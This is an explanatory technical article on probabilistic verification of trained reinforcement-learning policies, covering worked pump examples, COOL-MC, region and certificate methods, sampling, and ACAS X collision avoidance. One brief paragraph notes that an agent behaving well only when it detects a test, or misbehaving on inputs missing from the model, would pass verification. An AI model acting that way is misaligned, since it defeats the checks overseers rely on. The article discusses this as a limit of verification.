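# Where probabilistic verification of learned policies pays off: narrow controllers versus general agents

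## What a probabilistic guarantee about a trained policy means

Probabilistic policy verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. It computes a bound on how likely a trained decision-maker is to cause a specified failure, given a mathematical model of its surroundings. The decision-maker is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error against a reward. The technique behind it, probabilistic model checking, dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify randomised algorithms. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its spread to communication protocols, airbags, pacemakers, satellites and robots.

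Probabilistic verification requires specialists, computing time and someone willing to model the policy's environment, all of which are scarce. These resources can go to bounded subsystems where a failure would be serious, such as aircraft collision avoidance, industrial control, or a component that blocks another system's unsafe commands. They can also go to general-purpose agents, which do open-ended work in environments nobody has fully modelled and whose failures might eventually matter more. Which use improves safety more depends heavily on what a guarantee means, and a very small example illustrates most of that.

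### From a policy to a number

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The system's surroundings are modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) define an MDP as a finite set of states, including a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action available there. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states of interest. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

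An MDP alone has no single probability of failure, because nothing in it settles which actions the system will take. A policy settles that. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, then the system moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Summing over all actions removes them from the model and leaves the induced Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. Gross and Spieker (2024) build the chain this way in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program begins at the starting state, queries the trained network in every state it reaches, and adds only the transitions that the policy can bring about.

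The specification is the formal statement of what must or must not happen. A common language for it is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches a probability bound to a statement about how a run of the system unfolds. One formula will do here:

P≤0.02 [ F fail ]

"Fail" is a label on states, F means "eventually", and P≤0.02 requires the probability of the bracketed event to be at most 0.02. Together, they require the probability of ever reaching failure to be at most 0.02. Replacing F with F≤100 would count only the first 100 steps. Industry already works with bounds like this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that many technical standards for safety-critical equipment rest on "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

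Now suppose a pump is running too hot and its controller has entered a warning state. Under policy A the pump recovers in the next step with probability 0.90, stays in warning with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. Recovery and failure both end the episode. Call the probability of ever failing x. The pump can fail at once, or it can stay in warning and face exactly the same prospects again, so

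x = 0.01 + 0.09x, which gives x = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 0.011

Under policy B the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the same reasoning gives x = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.077. Policy A meets the formula, but policy B does not. The pump is five times as likely to fail under B as under A in any single step, but seven times as likely over the whole episode, because B also leaves it in danger for longer. A real verification solves the same kind of equation with one unknown per state, and much of the difficulty comes from the number of states.

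Judging policies by single decisions can rank them in the wrong order. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes a task that the system can attempt in two ways. The "risky" procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. The "safe" procedure succeeds with probability only 0.3 but otherwise returns the system to the start to try again. The risky procedure looks better on one attempt, but over a whole run, a policy that always chooses the safe procedure succeeds with probability 1. Closed-loop verification therefore checks the policy together with its environment over many steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also warns that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety, because small errors compound.

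### What the number depends on

Every guarantee of this kind applies only to a particular environment model, specification and exact policy. If any of these changes, the guarantee may no longer hold.

Take the environment model. Suppose the pump's true chance of failing in one step under policy A is 0.02 and not 0.01, with recovery at 0.89. Then x is 0.02 / 0.91, about 0.022, and policy A violates the formula it seemed to meet. The calculation was correct both times. Somebody had to estimate the transition probabilities from data or physics, and an error of one percentage point was enough to reverse the verdict. (How proofs can allow for such errors is a subject of its own.)

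The specification is just as easy to get wrong. The formula covered one episode of overheating. Under policy A, the chance of at least one failure is about 2.2% over two episodes and about 67% over a hundred. If warnings recur forever, the pump will eventually fail with probability 1, so a sensible bound for a long-running system has to be stated in terms of steps, hours or demands. The formula also doesn't require the pump to move any fluid, so a controller could satisfy it by shutting the pump down at the first sign of heat.

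Suppose A and B are two settings of one controller, and a trained network picks between them at random whenever the pump is in warning. The weighted sum above gives the resulting chain, which meets the formula as long as the network picks B's setting no more than about 18% of the time. The verifier therefore needs the network's real action probabilities, because an approximation can give a badly wrong answer. Gross and Spieker trained a policy for a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. Its probability of ever colliding was 0 when they assumed that it always takes its most likely action, but 1 when they kept its actual random choices. A small chance of a bad move, repeated without a time limit, is enough to produce that gap. The result also applies only to the exact policy that was checked, so it does not carry over to a network that engineers have since retrained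 or fine-tuned.

One can also verify the MDP without fixing a policy. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* explains that the bound must then hold for every possible policy in this widely used model checker. The pump fails that test because policy B is one of the possibilities. If an MDP passes, the result covers any network that anyone might install. More often, the figures describe the environment and don't show how the trained policy behaves. In another of Gross and Spieker's games, a chicken crosses a busy road. The environment allows a maximum crossing probability of 1.0, but the policy they trained achieved 0.7.

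### What it is not

A test result comes from running the system and counting failures. Policy B's failure probability is nearly four times the permitted maximum, yet it would complete ten test episodes without a failure about 45% of the time. To support the 0.02 bound at 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need 149 consecutive episodes without a failure. Policy A, which meets the bound, would achieve this only about one time in five. Solving the chain avoids this sampling problem, but tests can run on the real pump without anyone supplying transition probabilities, which is a considerable advantage when the model is doubtful.

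The word "probabilistic" causes some confusion here because it can describe either how often a policy fails or how confident we are in a verdict about it. Marzari and colleagues also use it for methods that sample a policy's behaviour and return a verdict with a stated confidence. If such a method gives 99% confidence that a policy meets its specification, the 99% measures the strength of the evidence. A failure probability of 1% per episode is a property of the pump, and it can be true even when the evidence leaves no doubt.

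A worst-case proof rules out failure on every possible run. No such proof is possible for Policy A, because its failure probability is above zero. A property can have probability 1 and still fail on some possible run. The lecture series *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands tails. An endless sequence of heads is possible, so tails does not come up on every possible run, but the probability that it comes up is 1. To prove that failure is impossible, a verifier needs to know which transitions can occur but not how likely they are, so the proof holds even if the probability estimates are wrong, provided that no possible transition has been left out. In many settings no worst-case proof is available, because sensors break and people step into the road, and some possible run ends in failure whatever the policy does.

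Finally, we can't infer a system's goals from the verified probability. The induced chain includes the policy's action probabilities but not the computation behind them, so two networks that act alike in every modelled state get the same result even if they have learned different goals. This hardly matters for a pump controller, but it matters a good deal for an agent that might behave well only when it detects a test. A policy will pass verification if its bad behaviour depends on an input missing from the model.

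### Narrow controllers and general agents

For verification, the useful distinction between "narrow" and "general" systems lies in five features that an engineer can count or check, rather than in how clever they are.

| Feature | Narrow controller | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | A handful to a few dozen | Open-ended: text, files, web pages, other people |
| Actions | A short list, or a few continuous settings | Any command or message it can compose |
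| Horizon | A known, fairly small number of steps | Hours or days, often with no fixed end |
| Environment model | Exists, and engineers can compare it with measurements | Nobody has one that covers the task |
| Specification | Failure is a definable set of states | Failure depends on context and on what the user meant |

Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the size of the state space. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states, and each additional variable of this kind multiplies that by ten. The cut-offs in the table are conventional, and a real system can be near the narrow end on one row and near the general end on another.

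A self-driving car has features of both a narrow controller and a general agent. Its actions are few (steering, throttle, brakes), and a collision is easy to define as a set of states. The car's own motion follows known physics, but the behaviour of other drivers and pedestrians is much harder to model. The input is camera images containing millions of numbers, unless verification starts after perception, from a list of tracked objects. At ten decisions a second, an hour's drive is 36,000 steps. The whole car therefore belongs well towards the general end, but its emergency braking, considered alone and given a distance and a closing speed, is a narrow controller.

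A coding agent confined to one repository (the folder that holds a software project's files) shows almost the reverse pattern. It acts by writing text, so if it composes a 20-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), it has 10^100 possibilities at each turn. But its environment is software, which engineers can copy, run and reset, so they can often use the real environment instead of a model of it. Part of the specification, "Never write to a file outside this folder", is as precise as anything in process control, but "Write correct code with no security holes" is imprecise, and for most projects nobody has written down what "correct" would mean. The agent's task places it near the general end of the range, while its confinement is a narrow property that engineers can state, and perhaps enforce, separately.

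A general agent operating a power grid is the hardest of these cases to place, because the grid itself is so well understood. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with grid operators, models grid control as an MDP, with a month of operation in five-minute steps. Its largest networks have 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators and up to 99 loads, and a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), the simulator used in *RL2Grid* represents active power with one number per generator, one per load and two per line. That makes 533 numbers for the largest network, before counting voltages, line status or maintenance schedules. The horizon is also demanding, because thirty days is 8,640 steps, and keeping the chance of a failure in that time under 0.02 requires an average risk per step below about one in 430,000.

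On the last two rows of the table, though, grid control looks narrow. A simulator with realistic physics exists, and the operators' constraints are explicit. Lines and generators must stay within their limits, and no part of the network may become cut off from the rest. A fixed-purpose grid controller therefore falls somewhere between narrow controllers and general agents, because the problem is large but has a good model and a clear specification.

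A language-model agent in the same control room is closer to a general agent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power systems from conventional forecasting and control models to agents that interpret requests in ordinary language, look up grid-specific knowledge, call outside solvers and coordinate work over many steps. One example is *Grid-Agent* (2025), which detects and repairs violations of grid limits and which its developers present as exploratory. Such an agent's relevant state includes the wording of the request, the documents it has retrieved and everything it has done so far. A policy with memory still induces a chain, but as Forejt and colleagues define it, each state of that chain is an entire history. The chain is therefore infinite unless the policy's memory is finite, and even a finite memory multiplies the number of states.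 Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind language models, among the field's open problems, partly because they reason over histories of varying length.

How much of this a verifier must deal with depends on how the developers connect the agent to the grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares several systems on whether a trusted tool does the calculation and whether the answer is explicitly checked before it is used. PowerGraph-LLM does neither, and the language model itself predicts the power-flow solution. Grid-Agent runs an established power-flow program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and the paper lists it as having a partial check. In a design like this, the agent's reasoning can remain unmodelled, but whether one proposed switching action overloads a line is a yes-or-no question with a few hundred known inputs and a physical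 model.

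## How trained policies are verified and how large they can be

Most verification tools for neural networks check a single decision, such as whether one switching action overloads a line. Many failures, however, develop over a series of decisions that each look acceptable. To verify a policy in closed loop, researchers list the states it can reach, divide a continuous state space into regions, search for a function that acts as a proof, or sample many runs. These methods give different kinds of guarantee and have different limitations. The published examples are small, and most have two to seven state variables.

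### Checking one decision at a time

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call single-decision checks "step-wise" verification. An engineer supplies a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and the tool searches for an input in X that f turns into an output in Y. Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains the current sensor reading and every reading within a small error of it, and Y contains every output that ranks "forward" above both "left" and "right". If no input in X produces an output in Y, sensor error within those limits can't make the robot drive into the obstacle at that moment.

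Some tools turn the network into logical constraints and search exactly, returning an input that causes an unsafe output if one exists. Others process the whole input set X at once and compute a range that is certain to contain every output. This is much faster, but the range can overlap the unsafe set Y even when no actual output does, and the tool then has to split X into pieces and try again. Neither approach needs an environment model, which helps explain why step-wise tools are the most mature in the field.

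A harder task is to find every unsafe input, so that engineers know where to retrain the network or override it. Marzari and colleagues report results for a network that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice. Exact enumeration of its unsafe inputs took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which works with bounds, covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds with no errors. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Giving up completeness for that speed makes good sense when deciding where to collect more training data, but not when a proof is needed, since almost a tenth of the unsafe region is still missing.

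Even the complete list of unsafe inputs covers only single decisions. It doesn't show whether an aircraft ever reaches those situations, or whether the next piece of advice would undo the harm. Only three of the methods in the survey's overview cover more than one step. Closed-loop verification also has no standard benchmarks, whereas developers of step-wise tools have an international competition. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. Researchers therefore report closed-loop run times for different tasks on different computers, so the times can't be used to rank the methods.

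### Listing the states a policy can reach

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that builds a policy's induced Markov chain automatically. An engineer writes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's modelling language, with each state a short list of whole numbers. The tool explores this model from the initial state, querying the network at each state it reaches. It then passes the chain to Storm, a model checker comparable to PRISM, which solves the equations. Gross and Spieker later extended the method to policies that choose actions at random.

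COOL-MC computes the failure probability for that policy in that model, to within a small numerical error. It only queries the network, so the number of layers affects only how long each query takes. But states and actions must be discrete, and the policy can't have any memory.

How much this saves depends on the task. In a taxi game, the full MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy visits only 252. In a game where the player dodges two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy can reach a million of the 1.08 million states, so the saving comes almost entirely from the transitions, which drop from 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and solving it took less than four. The check also worked for the 11 × 11 grid. For the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC spent 110 minutes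 building a chain of almost three million states, but the check then failed.

The numbers rise this quickly because a state contains six coordinates, two for the player and two for each obstacle, and the size of the chain is the sixth power of the grid's side. Adding two cells to each side triples the chain's size. This is known as state-space explosion, and better hardware helps little. Doubling the computer's memory would allow a grid with sides only about 12% longer.

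Policies that choose actions at random take longer to verify, because every action with a positive probability can lead to more states. On a smaller version of the obstacle game, Gross and Spieker needed 1.5 seconds and 625 states when they assumed that the policy always takes its most likely action. Keeping its random choices took 22 minutes and 15,625 states. Checking the same states without the network took two seconds, so nearly all the time went into building the chain from the network's outputs. Better engineering might shorten that step considerably, but it wouldn't reduce the number of states.

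Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied the tool to a more practical problem, maintaining three bridges on a shared budget. The policy makes one decision a year for 20 years, based on seven variables, and its network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions. The induced chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds. The probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55%, compared with zero under the best possible policy. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so the 3.55% applies only to the model.

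Once the tool is set up, an engineer can also change the policy's inputs and solve the chain again. When Gross made the network behave as if it were always in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests the policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end, when later collapses no longer counted against it. Replacing the usual ten-point rating of the first bridge's condition with a three-level one made almost no difference.

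An obvious objection to this example is that the full MDP was small enough to solve. That is how Gross knew the optimum was zero, but solving the MDP also yields an optimal policy, with no network to verify. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) addresses the same objection for a hospital model that PRISM or Storm could check directly. It argues that the full model shows only what the best and worst policies could achieve, while the induced chain shows what a particular policy does. That is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether to use an already trained policy, but it is less convincing for someone still choosing how to build the controller. For that person, the method is most useful when the full MDP is too large to solve but the induced chain is not, as in the 10 × 10 obstacle game.

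### When good decisions add up to a failure

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much single-decision and closed-loop results can differ. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave a language model an MDP, a requirement and the shape of an empty network. The language model wrote every weight as a number, without training the network, and Storm computed the probability that the resulting policy met the requirement. Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in three small environments. In all 18 runs, the first policy reached the best achievable probability.

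A stricter requirement gave more varied results. A taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while its fuel was below four units. One of the written networks met this requirement with probability 1, even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected the network against a list of optimal actions, which raised its accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker brought that probability back to 1.

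The accuracy score gives every state equal weight, but the taxi passes through only some of them. A policy can be wrong in most states and still make no mistakes on its own route, while one bad action on that route can break the requirement every time. The requirement can also be too narrow. All six networks built for two jobs completed both with probability 1. When Gross added a third job, four of them completed it with probability 1 and the other two never did. Those two made errors in states that come after the second job, which the original requirement didn't cover.

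These problems were tiny, with at most 16,496 states, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Even so, 40 of the language models' 95 answers contained a network of the wrong shape, usually because a layer had one or two rows too many or too few. These errors don't affect the soundness of the final check, because Storm evaluates the finished network however it was produced.

### Dividing a continuous space into regions

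Temperatures, speeds and angles take infinitely many values, so no program can list them all. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group them into boxes, each of which covers a range of every variable. Their program works through the boxes as follows:

1. It bounds the network's output over the whole box. If the bounds show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, the box stays as it is. Otherwise the program splits it and tries again.
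2. It computes a new box that contains every state to which the action could lead. The new box usually contains some unreachable states as well.
3. If the new box touches a failure state, the program counts it as a failure. If not, it repeats the process from there until it reaches the time limit.
4. PRISM computes the maximum probability of failure in the resulting model.

Each approximation never underestimates the risk of failure, so the result is at least as high as the true failure probability for every starting state in a box. Such a model is a sound over-approximation. It allows everything the original system can do and possibly more, so safety proved in the model also holds for the original system.

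In the 2020 experiments, the policy itself was deterministic and the randomness came from a faulty controller, which carried out each action twice with probability 0.2. A policy that chooses at random is harder to deal with, because its action probabilities can differ at every point of a region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. For each region R and action a, they compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U such that

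L(R, a) ≤ π(a | s) ≤ U(R, a) for every state s in R

The bounds come from mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is active. If the gap between L and U is too wide, the program splits the region. A model checker then finds the highest failure probability that the ranges allow. Bacci and Parker had to extend PRISM to do this, but Storm now supports interval MDPs too (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*).

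The overheating pump shows what the ranges do to a bound. Suppose that the network picks setting B with probability q. The pump then fails in the next step with probability 0.01 + 0.04q and stays in warning with probability 0.09 + 0.26q, so its chance of ever failing is

x = (0.01 + 0.04q) / (0.91 − 0.26q)

If one region covers all temperatures from 80 to 90 degrees, and q varies between 0.10 and 0.25 across it, the solver has to allow for 0.25 at every step. This gives a bound of about 0.024, which is above the pump's limit of 0.02. The pump may still be safe. If its warnings always occur below 85 degrees, where q is never more than 0.17, a model with a separate region for those temperatures would give a bound of 0.019, and the pump would pass.

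A high bound on failure probability may reflect a coarse model and not a dangerous policy, whereas a low bound holds however coarse the model is. The Bacci and Parker experiments of 2022 provide another example. One policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the bound was 0.63 when the program saved time by merging new regions into earlier ones that contained them, and 0.006 when it didn't. With eight-sided regions, the bound was 0 either way, so the policy was completely safe in the model and the 0.63 came entirely from the approximation. For a cruise-control policy, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the regions' shapes, the merging and how finely the program split the regions. The lowest bound took two and a half hours to compute.

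The method scales badly with the number of variables and the horizon. Each added variable multiplies the number of boxes, just as it multiplies the states in a discrete model. Splitting only where necessary helps but doesn't remove this growth. The boxes also tend to grow with each step, and unless the program keeps splitting them, the bound drifts upwards. Bacci and Parker allowed three hours for each check, and the longest horizons they could usually manage were 20 steps for the ball, seven for cruise control and six for balancing a pendulum. At ten decisions a second, seven steps would be less than a second of driving. The only randomness in these 2022 models comes from the policy, so the road and the other car behave completely predictably.

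### Neural certificates

A certificate avoids listing states or regions. It is a function V that assigns each state a number of at least zero, which one can think of as a level of danger. For a safety requirement, V must meet two conditions everywhere the system can go:

V(s) ≥ 1 for every failure state s

E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) for every other state s

Here s′ is the next state under the policy and E is the expected value. The second condition makes V a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a failure state from the starting state s₀ is at most V(s₀).

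The proof uses many runs of the system from s₀, each frozen if it fails. Since V never rises on average, its average over all the runs stays at or below V(s₀). V is at least 1 in each failed run and at least 0 in the others, so the share of failed runs is at most this average, and so at most V(s₀).

For the pump, let V be 1 in the failed state, 0 in the recovered state and 0.02 in the warning state. Under policy A, the expected next value from the warning state is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.0118. This is less than 0.02, so V certifies that the pump's failure probability is at most 0.02, with no limit on time. Under policy B, the expected next value is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.057. This is more than 0.02, so V does not certify the bound. Neither check requires solving for x.

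A similar rule shows that a system reaches its goal. It requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average at every step until the goal. Since V can't fall below zero, the system reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most V(s₀)/ε.

For a real system, the difficulty is finding V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network to act as V on a sample of states, penalizing each violation of the conditions. The verifier is a solver that searches the entire state space for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If it proves that there are none, the network is a valid certificate. Poor training can slow this loop but can't produce a false proof, provided the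 solver is correct. Engineers can also train the controller in the same loop, so that the controller and certificate fit each other.

This gives a sound upper bound over an unlimited horizon, which neither regions nor sampling can usually offer. Abate's main argument for certificates is that they avoid the finite models used in region-based methods, where programs either take a long time to build a compact model or quickly build a huge one. But the solver then has to handle V, the policy and the dynamics together, over a continuous space and averaged over the noise. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates move the difficulty of verification elsewhere and inherit the scaling problems of neural network verification. Abate reports no run times but calls the need for scalable solutions acute.

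A failed search also does not show that the policy is unsafe, since the network for V may be too small or the solver may have run out of time. Some researchers, including Abate, have replaced the solver with a statistical guarantee computed from the training samples. This scales better, but the certificate holds only with high confidence.

### Sampling runs

The remaining method is to run the policy many times in a simulated environment and count the failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues called deep statistical model checking. Their program simulates an MDP, queries the network for an action at every step, and checks whether each finished run meets the requirement. They tried it on a simplified racing game in which a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall.

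The number of runs depends on how precise the answer must be. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to set their sample sizes. To estimate a probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take n independent samples, where

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

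For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. A larger system makes each run slower, but the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network, so sampling still works on systems far too large for the other methods.

Sampling works poorly for rare events because making the margin of error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. A margin of one in 100,000 would take 18 billion runs. An engineer who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate and sees no failures needs fewer, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million still takes about three million runs. Each run also has to end, so sampling can't directly test a requirement with no time limit unless every run eventually reaches a final state.

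The guarantee is also weaker. At 95% confidence, the procedure can give a wrong answer up to one time in 20. The estimate also applies to starting states drawn at random, so it may hide a small group of very dangerous ones. This is why *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a study of aircraft collision avoidance, treats its model-checking bound as a guarantee but its simulation result as only an estimate.

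### Why the examples stay small

The table gives the size of some closed-loop checks that list states or regions. For methods based on regions, building the model takes most of the run time.

| Task | State variables | Horizon (steps) | Hidden layers × neurons | States or regions | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moving obstacles, random policy (Gross and Spieker) | 6 | 100 | 2 × 64 | 15,625 | 22 min |
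| Three bridges (Gross) | 7 | 20 | 4 × 512 | 27,856 | 51 s |
| Pendulum (Bacci and Parker, 2020) | 2 | 7 | 3 × 64 | about 225,000 | about 50 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart (Bacci and Parker, 2020) | 4 | 7 | 3 × 64 | about 75,000 | about 30 min |
| Bouncing ball (Bacci and Parker, 2022) | 2 | 20 | 2 × 32 | 6,273 | 33 min |
| Cruise control (Bacci and Parker, 2022) | 4 | 7 | 2 × 64 | 16,899 | 152 min |
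| Pendulum, random policy (Bacci and Parker, 2022) | 2 | 6 | 2 × 64 | 14,726 | 71 min |

The largest network in the table has one of the shortest run times because COOL-MC only queries it. Network size matters much more in the region-based checks because the program has to analyze all the inputs in a region at once. Querying a network and analyzing it over a region pose separate difficulties, though people often call both "exponential".

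Exact verification of a single decision is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU neurons, the common type that outputs either zero or its input. An algorithm that always did it in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Marzari and colleagues describe the worst-case running time as growing exponentially with the size of the network, which is true of existing exact methods. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to 2^128 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and in the worst case a solver may have to work through a large share of them.

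NP-hardness doesn't prove that every exact method must take exponential time. Some NP-hard problems have exact algorithms that run in subexponential time, although these can still be too slow to be practical.

The other difficulty is state-space explosion, which comes from the environment model. Solving a Markov chain takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 12 × 12 obstacle game has about three million reachable states whether the policy is a large network or a ten-line program, so a faster way to verify networks wouldn't reduce the number of states. An engineer can often replace a large network with a smaller one that behaves almost as well. To shrink the state space, however, the engineer has to leave a variable out of the model or measure it more coarsely, and then show that the change doesn't hide a failure.

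### Policies with memory

The methods so far assume that the policy's action depends only on the current state. Many policies receive only part of the state as input, so they store a memory of past observations. In a recurrent network, this memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step. The same observation can then lead to different actions, depending on what came before.

Verifying such a policy requires knowing which memories can occur. Existing tools usually let each number in the memory vary independently within a range, which allows many combinations that no real history could produce. Marzari and Marchesini published a method called RNN-ProVe in May 2026 to address this. They record the memories that arise while the policy trains and use them to train a classifier to judge which memories are possible in a given state. They then sample memories at random, discard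 those the classifier rejects, and count how often the policy chooses a forbidden action with the rest.

On a 4 × 4 navigation grid, with a memory of four numbers, an exact method found violations in 1.44% of possible memories and took 223 seconds. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, because most of the sampled memories could never occur. On a 16 × 16 grid, with a memory of 12 numbers, the exact method did not finish within its 45-minute limit. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% in 0.02 seconds, but the margin of error was 2.61 percentage points, so the result supports a violation rate of at most about 3.4%. The largest memory in the experiments had 32 numbers.

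Marzari and Marchesini prove that the exact version of this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic formula, which is a good reason to settle for an estimate. But the estimate depends on the training runs having covered the memories that will arise in use, and, like other sampling methods, it is weak on very rare violations. It also concerns only the policy's choice in a given situation and does not measure how often the policy gets into that situation during a run.

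Few tools can verify even a single decision by a transformer. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists only one, which would need substantial reworking before it could be used on trained policies. Many verifiers rely on networks being piecewise linear, like those built from ReLU neurons, and a transformer's attention mechanism is not piecewise linear. Tools like COOL-MC avoid this problem because they only query the network, and Gross cites work that verifies language models directly as policies. This is practical as long as the model sees only the current state of a small MDP. If its choices depend on everything it has read and written, the resulting Markov chain is far too large to build unless someone first condenses the agent's recorded behaviour into a small model.

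## Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance suits closed-loop verification about as well as any real application does, so if verification helped little here, it would be hard to expect much from it elsewhere. An encounter involves few variables and ends within a minute or so, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also developing a new system based on a Markov decision process, and it paid some researchers to check the design while there was still time to change it.

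All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS projects both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of g, and applies many rules to choose an instruction. Engineers wrote these rules by hand over many years. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), nobody still knew the justification for some of them.

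In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both had TCAS. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew followed its TCAS instruction, which was also to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting the first crew's descent and reversing the second crew's instruction. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but the TCAS logic still relied on a single prediction of what pilots would do.

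### From rules to a table

Kochenderfer and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre, worked on a replacement called the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). They modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and computed the best advice for each situation. The system has several variants. ACAS Xa gives pilots of large aircraft vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) attributes this difference to the lower performance of unmanned aircraft.

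*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes an early version of the vertical model. A state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two climb rates, the advice issued one second ago and whether the pilot is following it. A clock counts down from 40 seconds until the aircraft are at the same point on the map. Climb rates drift at random. A pilot given an ordinary instruction to climb or descend has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to obey it, so about 2.6% of pilots would not have reacted after 20 seconds.

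The main failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The designers gave it a large cost. They gave small costs to issuing advice, strengthening it or reversing it. Dynamic programming then fills in a table by working backwards from the end of the countdown. If T_t(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advice a in state s with t seconds left, then

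T_0(s, a) = the cost of an NMAC if s is one, and 0 otherwise

T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · min_a′ T_{t−1}(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the advice, and the sum is the average cost of everything that follows if the system always picks the lowest-cost advice. The calculation doesn't have to list the model's possible trajectories, which outnumber the particles in the universe. It takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of roughly 300 MB. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second, interpolates between the nearest entries in the table and issues the advice with the lowest expected cost.

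Aircraft collision avoidance suits a verifier very well because the policy is a fixed table that anyone with access can query, the environment model already exists, and a run lasts 40 steps. At its original resolution, the model has 4.8 million states.

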